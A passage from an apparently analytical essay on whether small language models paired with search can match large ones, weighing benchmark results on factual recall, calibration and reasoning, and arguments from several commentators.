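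Recent small models give the idea some support. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out that Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That was one point behind models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. In late 2025, the index mostly tested reasoning, coding and tool use, so it gave little weight to obscure facts.

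Li's results fit this pattern. Better training lets a small model reason as well as an older large one, but it does not let the model store more facts. Among 100 open models released between 2023 and 2026, accuracy on Li's questions did not clearly improve over time at a fixed size, and the critics confirmed this. Li nevertheless concludes that scaling has not ended, because facts still need parameters. A supporter of small cores could reply that search now supplies many of those facts at much lower cost.

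Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis (2025) dispute that search can replace stored knowledge. In *AA-Omniscience*, they argue that a model needs knowledge to search well, since it has to understand the context and recognise acronyms before it can write a good query. They support this with one example conversation rather than an experiment. Their main test of 6,000 questions allows no tools, so it shows that larger open models recall more facts, but not whether they also search better.

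The same test is somewhat encouraging for small models. A core that looks things up must recognise when it doesn't know an answer, and the larger models in this test were not consistently better at that. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, answered 16% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of the rest. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort answered 39% correctly but gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku may suit systems that send difficult questions to outside tools.

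Goedecke himself has three reasons to doubt that the most useful models will ever be excellent reasoners with almost no general knowledge. People learn general methods from concrete examples, and a model without those examples might lose the methods too. Broad abstractions may also need many parameters. And if large models stay ahead, users may keep choosing them however good small ones become.

Both sides can accept that storing facts takes parameters. They disagree about whether reasoning and using text also take parameters, and the evidence on that question varies by task. Search nearly erased the difference between cheap and expensive models on SimpleQA, but the stronger model kept a clear lead on the fusion questions. The larger model also kept a clear lead in two of the three families in Levy's multi-passage tests. The case for larger models is therefore weakest for single facts that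 are easy to search for, and stronger for questions that require combining or reasoning about the results.

Better training can narrow those differences too, as the newer Qwen models show. The anonymised models in *Knowledgeless Language Models* come closer to a direct test, because they separate factual recall from other abilities. When given text to work from, their confidence matched their accuracy more closely than ordinary models' did. But the largest had only 3 billion parameters, so they can't show whether a small core could reason as well as a frontier model.

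Even if small models with search eventually answer most questions, developers may still need large models to produce the training data. In a 2024 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy argued that models have to get larger before they can get smaller, because developers need large models to rewrite training data into a better form. The small Pleias models learned to read sources partly from examples that a larger model had written.
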